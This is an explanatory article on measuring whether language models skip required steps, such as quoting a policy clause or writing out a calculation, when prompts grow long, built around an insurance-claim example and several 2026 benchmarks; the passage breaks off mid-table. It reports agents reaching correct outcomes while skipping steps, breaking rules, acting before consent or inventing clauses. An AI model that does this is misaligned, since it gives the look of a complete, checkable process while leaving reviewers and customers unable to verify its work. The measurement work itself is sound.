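# How language models skip required steps when prompts are long, and how to measure it

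## Required steps, long prompts and why a missing step matters

A language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and writes text in reply. Companies that build products on these models use the prompt to ask a question and often also to specify how the model should answer it, such as by quoting the source first, showing the arithmetic, or confirming that the customer qualifies before sending a refund. A required step is anything the prompt requires the model to write or do in addition to giving the answer. Models sometimes leave out a required step and still give the right answer. A skip is a response in which a required step is missing or appears without actually being carried out.

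Researchers have not settled on a name for a correct result reached through a faulty process. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it a "false-pass" in *CXBench*, a test of customer-service agents (language models that act through software tools, for example by filing a form). *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success". Both terms cover more than skipped steps, since an agent can also break a procedure by doing something the rules forbid.

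### Tokens, context windows and prompts

Models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. As a rule of thumb, 100 tokens are about 75 words, according to UVA RC's *Terminology*, a glossary from the University of Virginia. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including both the prompt and the response. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and the company's other recent models.

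The system prompt is the part of the prompt where a developer sets rules for the whole conversation, usually out of the user's sight, so it is the natural place for required steps. An in-context example is a worked question and answer that the developer puts in the prompt to show the model what to do. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* explains that the model picks up the pattern without further training. An example can therefore demonstrate a required step as well as a style of answer.

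Hidden reasoning is text that a model produces before its visible response and that the user may not see. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, it can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, and developers can ask for a summary but not for the text itself. If the prompt requires a written calculation and the model does it only in its hidden reasoning, the reader still does not get it in the response.

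### Kinds of required step

Developers who work with long documents often ask the model to quote its evidence. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends having the model quote relevant passages before starting the task, because this helps it focus on what is relevant to the question. The advice goes back at least to Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023), a case study that tested quotations, as well as worked examples about other parts of the same document. Quotations are easy to verify, since a program can search the source for the exact words. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a system for collecting facts about healthcare software that checks quotations by plain string comparison, without asking a model.

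A written calculation lets a reader follow how the model got from the inputs to a number. Some prompts also specify how the model must do the calculation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, that had got a perfect score for their outcome. In 11 instances, the agent had been told to use a calculator tool but did the arithmetic in its text instead. One of the sums, $248 + $259 = $507, was right.

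A check that is required before an action is useless if it comes afterwards. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), in *BABA-Bench*, tested agents that help patients get care and needed a patient's consent before sending records to a clinic. An agent that sends the records first cannot correct the mistake by asking for consent later. *trajectory-judge* (2026) classifies this kind of fault as a "skipped precondition" and gives the example of issuing a refund without checking eligibility.

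Other prompts require a fixed line or field, such as a reference number or a legal notice. Yu and colleagues open with the example of a customer who disputes an unauthorized transaction. Under Regulation E, a US rule, a bank that wants written confirmation of an oral report must say so when the customer makes the report and give the address for sending the confirmation. Two agents file identical disputes, and the records look the same even though only one agent gives the notice.

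Whether a step is required can depend on the case. *ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore identifies which obligations a query activates before looking for omissions. For example, if a policy does not cover an insurance claim, the response does not need to calculate a payment to be complete.

### An insurance claim

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to handle claims on household policies. The system prompt contains a 40-page policy and several worked examples. For each claim the policy covers, the model must copy the applicable clause after "Clause:", write out the calculation after "Calculation:", and give the amount after "Answer:". The clause and the calculation are the required steps.

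A pipe bursts and ruins a customer's kitchen floor, and the customer claims $3,200 for repairs. A complete response is:

> Clause: "7.2 Escape of water. We pay the cost of repairs, less a deductible of $500, up to a limit of $10,000."
>
> Calculation: $3,200 − $500 = $2,700, which is below the limit.
>
> Answer: $2,700

The model might also jump straight to the amount:

> Answer: $2,700

Both responses give the right amount, so they both count towards lenient accuracy, which depends only on the final answer. Only the complete response counts towards strict accuracy.

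### Why the bare amount is a failure

The employee who has to approve the payment sees only the amount, so checking it means finding the clause in 40 pages and redoing the sum, which is the work the insurer wanted the model to save. The amount can also be right even if the model used the wrong clause. Suppose clause 7.5, on storm damage, has the same $500 deductible but a limit of $5,000. A model that wrongly applied the storm clause would still arrive at $2,700 for this floor. On the next burst pipe, with a bill of $9,000, it would arrive at $5,000 when the customer is due $8,500. If the model's answer had included the clause, the employee could have caught the mistake on the first claim.

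Using another language model as the reviewer does not solve this problem. Singh and colleagues took 200 clean runs of written procedures and made copies with one known fault each, such as an omitted step or a wrong branch. Judge models given only the output had an average detection score of 0.495. Judges also given the record of the run averaged 0.570, and the best of them still missed 29% of the faulty cases. The four judges were GPT-5.4 and older or smaller models, so a current model may well do better, but no judge can check a clause that is missing from the response.

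Insurers may also be legally required to cite the policy clause to the customer. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Claims settlement standards applicable to all insurers* requires an insurer that denies a claim to explain the denial in writing and refer specifically to any policy provision behind it. A Kansas Insurance Department rule bars insurers from denying a claim because of a policy provision unless the denial refers to that provision. These rules cover denials, so they don't apply to the $2,700 payment. But a model that habitually leaves out the clause could also leave it out of a denial, which would then be defective even if the policy plainly excluded the loss.

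A missing step can also break the software that uses the response. If the insurer's claims system reads the text after "Clause:" and stores it with the payment, a response without that text makes the program halt or, worse, file the payment with an empty field. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature holds a response to a fixed set of fields, and OpenAI lists an omitted key (a named field) among the faults this prevents. The feature guarantees that the field exists, but not that it contains the right clause, or any clause at all.

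Some required steps exist only to help the model get the answer right, and if the answer is right anyway, little is lost by skipping them. OpenAI now advises developers to give its reasoning models a clear goal and an explicit description of the output "without prescribing every intermediate step". Skipping a step of this kind may only mean that the developer can delete the instruction. But a skipped step does matter when a person or another system uses it, as the employee and the claims system both use the clause.

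Yu and colleagues ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks. Of the 840 runs, 582 reached the right outcome, but 466 of those (80%) failed the process check. That 80% is not a skip rate, because the check also covers forbidden promises and steps in the wrong order, and a single failed item fails the run. In 329 of the 466 cases, the verdict rested on a judging model alone. Vasudevan and colleagues graded their runs with a fixed program and found that 254 of 921 successful runs (28%) broke at least one rule. In 164 of the 921, the agent lacked a permission it needed, which is close to a skip in the strict sense. The tasks and rules differ too much to compare the two percentages, but in both tests the outcomes alone made the agents look more reliable than they were.

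### What counts as a skip and what does not

A skip is easy to confuse with other faults. The table sorts some possible responses to the burst-pipe claim.

| Response | Amount | Skip? |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 7.2, the full calculation, "Answer: $2,700" | Right | No |
| "Answer: $2,700" and nothing else | Right | Yes |
| "Clause: see policy. Calculation: deductible applied. Answer: $2,700" | Right | Yes, the steps are there in name only |
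| Clause 7.2, the full calculation under the label "Working:", "Answer: $2,700" | Right | No, a formatting fault |
| Clause 7.2, "$3,200 − $500 = $2,600", "Answer: $2,600" | Wrong | No, a wrong answer |
| "Answer: $2,600" and nothing else | Wrong | Yes, and a wrong answer too |
| A statement that the model cannot assess claims | None | No, a refusal |

A badly formatted step may break the claims system just as a missing one does, but it is not a skip, because the employee can still read and check it. Singh and colleagues also separate violations of the output format from omissions. A refusal contains no clause and no calculation, but it is not a skip either, because the model has declined the whole task and given no answer that needs their support. The same applies to a response that hits a length limit before it states the amount. An invented clause, with wording found nowhere in the policy,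 is a skip because the model has copied nothing, and the employee may trust the result.

### The question of length

Long prompts are common in this kind of work. At 500 words a page, the 40-page policy comes to about 27,000 tokens, and 30 worked claims of 250 words each add another 10,000. Together they fill less than 4% of a one-million-token window, so the instruction to copy the clause easily fits, but the model may still not follow it. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. That doesn't establish that models skip more required steps, because a model could get more amounts wrong and still copy the clause every time.

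A high rate of skips on long tasks would not show that length causes them, because long tasks also tend to be hard. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. Long prompts also tend to ask for more. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, the model spliced 6% of its quotations when it had to report one relation and 15% when it had to report four to seven.

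We could give a model the same burst-pipe claim and the same three instructions twice, once with a one-page policy and no worked claims, and once with all 40 pages and 30 worked claims. Does the model leave out the clause or the calculation more often in the long version, and how could we tell whether the length is the cause?

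## Scoring the same responses strictly and leniently

To find out whether the 40-page policy makes the model leave out the clause more often, the insurer has to collect responses and count the omissions. Each response gets two yes-or-no marks. A means that the final amount is correct, and S means that the response contains every required step. The insurer determines A by comparing the amount with the correct one, and S by using a step detector, a program or judging model that looks for the clause and the calculation.

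### The formulas

In the table, P(...) stands for the share of all responses for which the statement in brackets is true.

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient accuracy | P(A) | Share of responses with the correct answer |
| Strict accuracy | P(A and S) | Share with the correct answer and every required step |
| Strict-lenient gap | P(A) − P(A and S) = P(A and not S) | Share that are correct but skip a step |
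| Strict/lenient ratio | P(A and S) ÷ P(A) | Share of the correct responses that contain every step |
| Skip rate | P(not S) | Share of all responses, right or wrong, that skip a step |
| Length effect | Gap with the long prompt − gap with the short prompt | How much the gap grows with length |

Both accuracies have to come from the same responses. Strict accuracy then can never exceed lenient accuracy, and the gap between them consists of specific responses that someone can read. If the insurer ran the claims once for the lenient score and again for the strict one, chance differences between the runs would affect the gap and could even make it negative. Refusals and responses that stop before giving the amount stay in the total and count as wrong, but they do not count as skips.

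Yu and colleagues define their "false-pass" by the same formula as the gap, where A is the correct business outcome and S is compliance with the process. Some question-answering tests similarly give credit for an answer only if it comes with the right evidence.

Averaging the two marks would be a poor substitute, because a bare "Answer: $2,700" would earn half the credit of a complete response. *Beyond Task Completion* makes the same objection to existing ways of scoring agents, where good marks elsewhere can offset a violation.

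### 500 claims with a short and a long prompt

Suppose the insurer runs 500 claims through the model twice, once with the short prompt and once with the long one. Every response includes an amount.

| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right amount, all steps | 441 | 301 |
| Right amount, step missing | 9 | 129 |
| Wrong amount, all steps | 49 | 10 |
| Wrong amount, step missing | 1 | 60 |
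| **Lenient accuracy** | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| **Strict accuracy** | 88.2% | 60.2% |
| **Strict-lenient gap** | 1.8 points | 25.8 points |
| **Strict/lenient ratio** | 98.0% | 70.0% |
| **Skip rate** | 2.0% | 37.8% |

The length effect is 25.8 − 1.8 = 24.0 points, which is also the fall in strict accuracy (28.0 points) minus the fall in lenient accuracy (4.0 points). An insurer that checked only the amounts would see the 4-point fall and might well accept it.

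Evaluators can also split the gap by step. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, does this for runs that reach their goal. It first counts those that broke a rule, then those that kept the rules but lack the required evidence. One of its made-up examples is a code repair that passes every test and changes no protected file, although the agent never ran the tests on the version it submitted.

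For the insurer, suppose that 90 of the 129 correct but incomplete responses lack the clause and the other 39 have the clause but lack the calculation. Counting the clause first splits the gap into 18.0 points for the clause and 7.8 for the calculation. If 20 of the 90 also lack the calculation, counting the calculation first gives 11.8 points for the calculation and 14.0 for the clause. The total is the same, but responses that lack both count against whichever step comes first, so it is safer to publish a separate rate for each step.

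### What the gap misses

The gap counts a skip only when the answer is right. Suppose the long prompt had instead produced 330 right amounts, 301 of them with all the steps, and 170 wrong amounts, 160 of them with a step missing. The model would still skip a step in 29 + 160 = 189 responses, so the skip rate would still be 37.8%, and strict accuracy would still be 60.2%. But lenient accuracy would drop to 66.0%, which would shrink the gap to 5.8 points and the length effect to 4.0.

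The only difference between the two outcomes is that 100 responses without a step now have the wrong amount. We would expect this pattern if the model needs the written calculation to get the sum right, because skipping it then lowers both accuracies. An insurer that looked only at the gap would conclude that prompt length had hardly affected whether the model wrote the steps, when the model was skipping them just as often as in the other outcome and getting more amounts wrong as a result.

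The reason is visible if we write the gap as a product:

> gap = skip rate × share of skipping responses that are correct

The gap is 37.8% × 68.3% = 25.8% in the first outcome and 37.8% × 15.3% = 5.8% in the second. A small gap can therefore mean that the model rarely skips steps, or that it often skips them and usually gets the answer wrong when it does, so any report of the gap should also give the skip rate.

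The two accuracies give only a range for the skip rate. It must be at least the gap between them and at most 100% minus strict accuracy, so for the long prompt it lies between 25.8% and 39.8%. The range is often much wider. Across the 1,974 patient-advocacy runs by Vasudevan and colleagues, agents reached the required outcome in 46.7% of runs and did so while keeping every rule in 33.8%, so the share of runs that broke a rule could be anywhere between 12.9% and 66.2%.

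Some studies examine only successful runs, which isn't enough to calculate even the gap between strict and lenient scores. *Willful Disobedience* found at least one procedural violation in 48 of its 58 perfect-score runs, or 83%. That figure is 100% minus the ratio of the strict score to the lenient score, except that it counts violations of every kind, not only skipped steps. Because it excludes unsuccessful runs, it doesn't show how often the agent broke procedure overall.

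### When the ratio is more useful than the gap

The gap can't exceed lenient accuracy, so a model that is rarely right can't have a large gap. The ratio doesn't have this problem. The table shows four of the 14 models that Vasudevan and colleagues tested, with gaps and ratios calculated from their scores. "Strict" here means the agent had every permission it needed, had evidence for what it did and took no prohibited action.

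| Model | Lenient | Strict | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 29.1 points | 64% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 13.5 points | 80% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 53.9% | 46.1% | 7.8 points | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 6.4% | 7.1 points | 47% |

GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Haiku 4.5 have almost the same gap between their outcome and strict scores, but Haiku broke a rule in more than half of its successful runs, compared with about one in seven for Terra. Haiku's gap is small only because it had so few successes. The choice of score also changes which model comes first. Claude Opus 5 leads Grok 4.6 by 15.6 points on outcomes but ties with it on strict passes. With only 47 cases, the test can't reliably separate the top six models on the strict score.

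The ratio has a drawback too, since it doesn't show how many responses are involved. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested models on written business procedures and found that they gave correct answers without making the prescribed tool calls in 2.1% to 4.5% of all trials. In the "know your business" domain, such answers made up 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers. The larger figures would matter more to a bank that used the model only for that work.

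The accuracy score in *One Step at a Time* also shows how much results depend on the definition of S. It counts a correct answer if the trial's coverage of the procedure reaches 0.5, so a trial can pass with part of the procedure missing. Under the definition used here, a trial fails if even one step is missing.

### Why more steps mean lower strict accuracy

A response passes the strict test only if it includes every required step, so each extra step is another chance to fail. If a model includes each step with probability p, independently of the others, it includes all n steps with probability pⁿ. When p is 98%, the model includes every step 96% of the time for two steps, 82% for ten and 67% for twenty. To include all of ten steps 95% of the time, it would need a p of about 99.5%.

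Steps are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the success rate. It overestimates when p comes from prompts that ask for one thing at a time. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, combined formatting rules in the same prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older reasoning model, followed a single rule 99.0% of the time. By the formula, it should follow five such rules together about 95% of the time, but it did so only 47.5% of the time. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because there were only ten prompts for each combination of settings.

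Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested the formula more systematically, with up to ten instructions on the same writing task. When they multiplied success rates measured one instruction at a time, the prediction was off by an average of 21 percentage points for five instructions and 34 for ten. When they used rates measured with all the instructions present, the error fell to 4 and 2 points. So the instructions failed more or less independently, but each one failed more often when the others were present. In a separate test on code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule and 2% of the time when there were five others. The code still passed its tests about as often, so lenient accuracy barely changed while strict accuracy fell. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may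 do better.

On larger tasks, the formula can greatly underestimate how often a model meets every requirement. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked coding agents against an average of 32.7 requirements per task. Claude Opus 4.5 met 85.6% of the requirements. If failures were independent, it would have met all of them in less than 1% of tasks, but it did so in 28.1%. *ARE-bench* (2026), in which agents take over real research projects partway through, has an average of 15.6 requirements per task. GPT-6.1-Sol met 92.7% of them. With independent failures, it would have met every requirement in about 31% of tasks, but it did so in 66.2%. These comparisons are rough because the number of requirements varies between tasks, but the differences are too big for that to matter much. Failures are probably concentrated in the harder tasks, so more of the other runs have none.

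*ARE-bench* shows how much a strict score depends on the list of requirements. For three of the models, it kept the deliveries and the verdicts fixed and changed only which requirements counted. Kimi-K3 passed 69.8% of runs when the list covered the requested deliverables and general professional standards, but only 28.4% of the same runs when the list also covered requirements from earlier in the project and from the project's files. The strict score does not measure skipping, because most of the failed runs contain wrong work, with or without missing work.

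The insurer's short and long prompts therefore have to require the same steps. If the long prompt also asked for a reference number and a legal notice, strict accuracy would probably fall even if length had no effect.

### IFEval's "strict" and "loose" mean something else

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses another pair of scores with similar names. It introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a simple program can verify, such as "write in more than 400 words". IFEval's strict score checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Its loose score is meant to correct for harmless formatting. For example, if the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text make a plain text comparison fail.

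To get the loose score, the program makes eight versions of each response by applying every combination of three edits, including none. The edits are removing the bold and italic marks, deleting the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and deleting the last line. The response passes if any version passes. Zhou and colleagues warn that this lets some real failures through. For example, a response over a word limit might pass once its first line is gone.

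IFEval also counts in two ways. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions it followed. These were the original results, in percent, for two models that are now long out of date:

| | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 76.89 | 43.07 |
| Prompt-level, loose | 79.30 | 46.95 |
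| Instruction-level, strict | 83.57 | 55.76 |
| Instruction-level, loose | 85.37 | 59.11 |

The scores are still in use. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, reports them at both levels.

All three edits remove text, so none of them can supply a clause that the model never wrote. Loose scoring therefore forgives stray formatting but not a missing step. IFEval also doesn't check whether an answer is correct, and many of its prompts, such as requests for an essay, have no single correct answer. Suppose an IFEval-style program requires one line that begins with "Clause:" and one that begins with "Calculation:". This is how it would mark some responses to the burst-pipe claim, compared with the scores defined above:

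| Response | Lenient | Strict | IFEval loose | IFEval strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Complete and correct, with the labels in bold | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "Answer: $2,700" and nothing else | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Both steps, but "Answer: $2,600" | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The most important response here is the one that gives only the amount and omits the clause. It fails under both IFEval's strict and loose scoring, so a model that skips the clause in every response could show no difference between the two scores.

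Other researchers call a score "strict" when it requires the answer itself to be in a set format. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) scores school arithmetic in two ways. Its strict score accepts an answer only inside a box on the last line, while its content score attempts to extract the answer even if the format is wrong. Three of the researchers read 215 responses that failed the strict score but passed the content score, and judged 98.1% of them correct. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) similarly separates "strict" scoring from "lenient" parsing, but uses the lenient version only to diagnose failures.

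Lenient accuracy as defined here should count a correct answer even when its formatting is wrong. "The customer is due $2,700" still gives the right amount without the label "Answer:". A program that marks it wrong lowers lenient accuracy and can make the gap between strict and lenient accuracy look smaller than it is.

### Why the test needs a condition with no required steps

Asking the model for a step can change its answer, although so far we have assumed that the required steps don't affect lenient accuracy. Writing out a calculation may help the model get the sum right, but the extra demand may also distract it.

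Qi, Peng and colleagues measured the distraction in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026). They gave 21 models problems in mathematics, code and multi-hop question answering (questions that require combining several facts), and for each model kept only the problems it solved. They then took five constraints from the model's own successful answer, one each on its method, length, style, keywords and structure, and added them to the prompt. The original answer already met these constraints, so in principle adding them should not have made the problem harder. In a manual check, 195 of 200 constraints matched the original answer.

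SustainScore is the share of previously solved problems that a model still solves. Averaged over the three kinds of problem, it ranged from 64.1% for a very small model to 91.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of those tested and now an older model. A model that follows instructions well can still have a low SustainScore. GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.9% on IFEval but still solved only 50.8% of the coding problems it had solved before. In a separate test with required keywords, eight models met an average of 94% of the constraints but solved only 84% of the mathematics problems they had solved before.

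In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up the crabs that three people owned, using at least 18 sentences and avoiding the word "metal". It correctly worked out 40, 36 and 46, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122. Other failures were closer to a formatting fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to use the word "close" in a function or variable name, wrote sound code but renamed the function the problem specified. The researchers also found that attention (the weight a model gives each token) to the constraints was higher in failed responses than in successful ones. This is consistent with the constraints distracting the models, but doesn't prove it.

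Constraints also make a prompt longer, so Qi and colleagues rewrote the mathematics problems to the same length without adding constraints. Six models still solved 92.6% to 97.9% of the problems they had previously solved after the rewriting, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% with the constraints. The loss from rewriting, which Qi and colleagues call negligible, is a good part of the total. For example, Qwen2.5-14B lost 9.7 points with the constraints and 6.8 with the rewriting alone. Some loss is expected after any rewording, because the researchers selected problems that the model had solved once, perhaps partly by luck. The constraints themselves lowered scores by a further 2.9 to 8.0 points across all six models, a smaller effect than it appears from the headline scores.

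Most of these constraints are not required steps. The closest to one is the constraint on method, which can tell the model to show its arithmetic step by step. When it was the only constraint, the 15 smaller models still solved an average of 90.4% of the mathematics problems they had solved without it.

To measure how much a demand lowers accuracy, the runs with and without it have to use the same task. Mittal reports that a formatting rule cut o4-mini's accuracy from 93% to 27%. But the 27% is for prompts with three arithmetic problems, while the 93% is an average over prompts with a single question, some of them trivia. Without a run on three problems and no rule, we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the rule and how much to the extra problems.

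The insurer should therefore also run the 500 claims with each prompt while asking only for the amount. Suppose the model then gets 455 right with the short prompt (91.0%) and 450 with the long one (90.0%). When the insurer also asked for the steps, lenient accuracy was 90.0% with the short prompt and 86.0% with the long one. Length alone lowers accuracy by 1 point, and asking for the steps lowers it by 1 point with the short prompt and 4 points with the long one. Without the extra runs, the insurer would have attributed the whole 4-point fall in lenient accuracy to length.

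These runs also help interpret the outcome in which only 330 of the long responses were right and 160 of the wrong ones lacked a step. If the model gets 450 right when the prompt doesn't require a calculation, and the step detector confirms that it isn't writing one anyway, then missing calculations can't be the main reason for the wrong amounts, even though the earlier result suggested they were. More likely, the requirement to show steps interfered with the answer, or the same claims caused both the skips and the mistakes.

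## Building a test in which only length changes

The insurer's short and long prompts differ in more than length. The long one has 39 more pages of policy, including some clauses that resemble the right one. It also has 30 worked claims, and the instruction to copy the clause may be much further from the claim. Any of these differences could have produced the 24.0-point length effect in the 500 claims. To find out which did, the insurer has to change them one at a time, and it needs a step detector that works as well on the long runs as on the short ones.

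### Choosing the questions and the step

The test should start from questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is short, because only those can show a drop in accuracy when the prompt is longer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) builds its long tasks from school arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and short programming problems, because most models do well on these when they are short.

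If the insurer keeps only the claims that the model got right in a trial run, it has to run the short prompt again on those claims. Some of the trial successes were luck, so the trial run can't also serve as the short-prompt result.

The required step should be one that a program can recognise. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that many earlier tests used instructions that differed in difficulty or needed a judging model, which made it hard to say what their scores measured. In Kutomanov's own test, the model gets a meaningless text and a list of very simple rules, each of which replaces one word with another, so every replacement has exactly one right outcome. The test produced 642,430 separate pass-or-fail trials from 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, an older model.

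Copying a policy clause is similar to that task but more realistic. Each claim has one applicable clause, and the policy gives its exact wording. "Confirm that the customer qualifies" would be a worse choice because a model could phrase the confirmation in many ways.

Fixed labels also help. *PAIR* (2026), which presents a method for running models with less memory, uses a prompt that requires a sentence or two of reasoning and then a line that begins "Final Answer:". A program can easily find the answer, but the reasoning has no label, so the program can detect only that some text comes before the answer. That text might be "Sure, happy to help." The insurer's prompt avoids this problem by labeling each step.

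### Making the prompt longer in one way at a time

The simplest way to lengthen a prompt is to add filler text. Du and colleagues put the evidence for each problem first and the question last, with filler between them. They tested both essays and blank space as filler, since essays might distract the model as well as lengthen the prompt. Accuracy fell in both versions for most of the models. In separate runs, they also asked the models to recite the evidence and the question word for word. A model that can recite the text has found it, so a wrong answer must have another cause.

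The insurer can use the recitation check by giving the model the long prompt and asking it to repeat the instruction about the clause. This also has to be a separate run, because reciting the instruction just before answering might make the model follow it.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) studies prompts that contain many items to process. To vary the amount of text without changing the number of items, it lengthens each item with filler such as "The sky is blue" and ends the filler with a line that marks it as irrelevant. However, a model told which text to ignore may perform better than one reading a real policy.

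*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) uses texts at their natural length instead of adding filler, and presents this as stronger evidence that length is the cause. The texts are more realistic, but the short ones come from SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia passages, and the long ones from NarrativeQA, which asks about whole stories. If a model does worse on the long texts, it may just be because questions about stories are harder for it.

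A grid of seven prompts is enough for the insurer. In every prompt, the same policy page, which includes the applicable clause, comes right before the claim. Each prompt also has at least three worked claims as examples, because example length can't vary without examples. The totals exclude the instruction and the claim, which are short and the same in every prompt.

| Prompt | Filler, tokens | Worked claims | Words in each | Instruction | Total tokens |
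|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 3 | 250 | At the start | 1,700 |
| Some filler | 9,000 | 3 | 250 | At the start | 10,700 |
| Much filler | 35,000 | 3 | 250 | At the start | 36,700 |
| Many examples | 0 | 30 | 250 | At the start | 10,700 |
| Long examples | 0 | 3 | 2,500 | At the start | 10,700 |
| Base, instruction last | 0 | 3 | 250 | Next to the claim | 1,700 |
| Some filler, instruction last | 9,000 | 3 | 250 | Next to the claim | 10,700 |

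Four of the five longer prompts have the same total length, so the insurer can compare them without length getting in the way.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| "Some filler" with "Base" | Added length, together with a greater distance between instruction and claim |
| "Some filler, instruction last" with "Base, instruction last" | Added length alone, because the instruction stays next to the claim |
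| "Some filler" with "Some filler, instruction last" | The place of the instruction in a long prompt |
| "Much filler" with "Some filler" | Whether still more text makes the model skip more |
| "Many examples" with "Some filler" | Ten times as many examples, at the same total length |
| "Long examples" with "Some filler" | Longer examples, at the same total length |

With 500 claims, the grid needs 3,500 responses. To measure the effect of the real policy as well, the insurer can replace 26,000 tokens of filler in "Much filler" with the policy's other 39 pages. The total length stays the same, so any difference in the results comes from the pages' content, such as the similar clause on storm damage.

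### Examples that show the step

Every worked claim should include the clause and the calculation. If 10 of the worked claims in the 30-example prompt leave out the calculation, the model learns to skip it, and the skipping looks like an effect of length. The easiest safeguard is to run the step detector on the examples before running it on any responses.

In the long examples, the insurer should add the extra words to the customer's account of the damage and leave the sample answer unchanged. Otherwise the insurer changes both the length and the pattern the model is supposed to copy.

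Examples taken from real files are often inconsistent. To measure the effect, developers can add a prompt with 30 worked claims, 15 of which lack the calculation, and compare the results with those from the prompt in which all 30 are complete.

### Keeping the number of turns fixed

A turn is one message in a conversation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) showed in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the number of turns can affect a model's answers even when the text is short. They took tasks in areas such as programming, arithmetic and database queries, and split each instruction into pieces. A language model playing the user then revealed at most one piece per turn. The 15 models tested did 39% worse on average than when they got the whole instruction at once, even though the scoring counted the best answer from any turn. All the tasks fit into 20,000 tokens and most into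 8,000, which is short by current standards.

Splitting an instruction also rewords it, and the rewording could have caused the drop. To test this, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces in a single message as bullet points. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains only a small part of the loss. In a smaller experiment with two OpenAI models, performance fell sharply even when the instruction came in only two pieces.

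Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a slightly smaller drop, 33% instead of 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants, not to a lack of ability. Whichever explanation is right, a test that sends the short prompt as one message and the long one as several doesn't isolate the effect of length.

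This can happen by accident, because developers often supply worked examples as invented earlier exchanges, with the claim as a user's message and the sample answer as the reply. Thirty examples then add 60 messages, while three add six. If the insurer puts all the examples inside one message, the number of turns stays at one in every cell of the grid.

### Building the step detector

The detector for the clause can be a few lines of code. It standardizes line breaks, spacing and quotation marks in both texts, then searches the response for the wording of the applicable clause. It should search the whole response, not only the text after "Clause:", because a model that puts the clause under the wrong label has made a formatting error but hasn't skipped the step.

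Exact matching fails when the model has spliced a quotation together from two passages, even though the model did copy text. The program behind *Every Edge Needs a Quote* finds and repairs such splices. The insurer's detector could likewise search for each part separately and count splices as their own category. It should also keep a separate count of real clauses that don't apply to the claim, since in those cases the model carried out the step but got it wrong.

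The detector also has to catch steps that have a label but no content, such as "Clause: see policy". The search for the clause's wording already catches these. For the calculation, the program can require the claim amount, at least one other number and an arithmetic sign. It shouldn't require the right result, since a wrong calculation is not a skipped step. Before the real run, the insurer can write 20 or 30 responses with empty steps, such as "Calculation: deductible applied", and check that the detector flags them all.

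Some steps have no fixed wording, so a judging model has to detect them. Judging models can be much too lenient. Harada and colleagues also used one to score responses to ten simultaneous instructions, and Kutomanov notes that it gave 0.657 where a program gave 0.213. Judging models also differ from one another. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared several on a set of ambiguous cases. With a basic prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro was right in 76.6% of cases and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 33.0%, and nearly all of Gemini's errors were too lenient. A longer judging prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 62.8% to 71.3% but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro to 66.0%. An insurer that changes the judge or its prompt halfway through a test therefore can't directly compare the results from before and after the change.

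The judge should see only the response and the applicable clause, not the prompt. If it had to read 40 pages for the long runs and one page for the short ones, its own errors might increase with prompt length. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* similarly limits its judging models to nine fixed criteria and at most 6,000 characters of text.

### What detector errors do to the result

A detector can miss a step that is there, or accept one that isn't. Write m for the share of complete responses that it marks as incomplete, and f for the share of incomplete responses that it accepts. If neither share depends on whether the answer is right, then:

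> measured gap = true gap × (1 − f) + strict accuracy × m

The table applies this to the 500 claims.

| Detector | Short gap | Long gap | Length effect |
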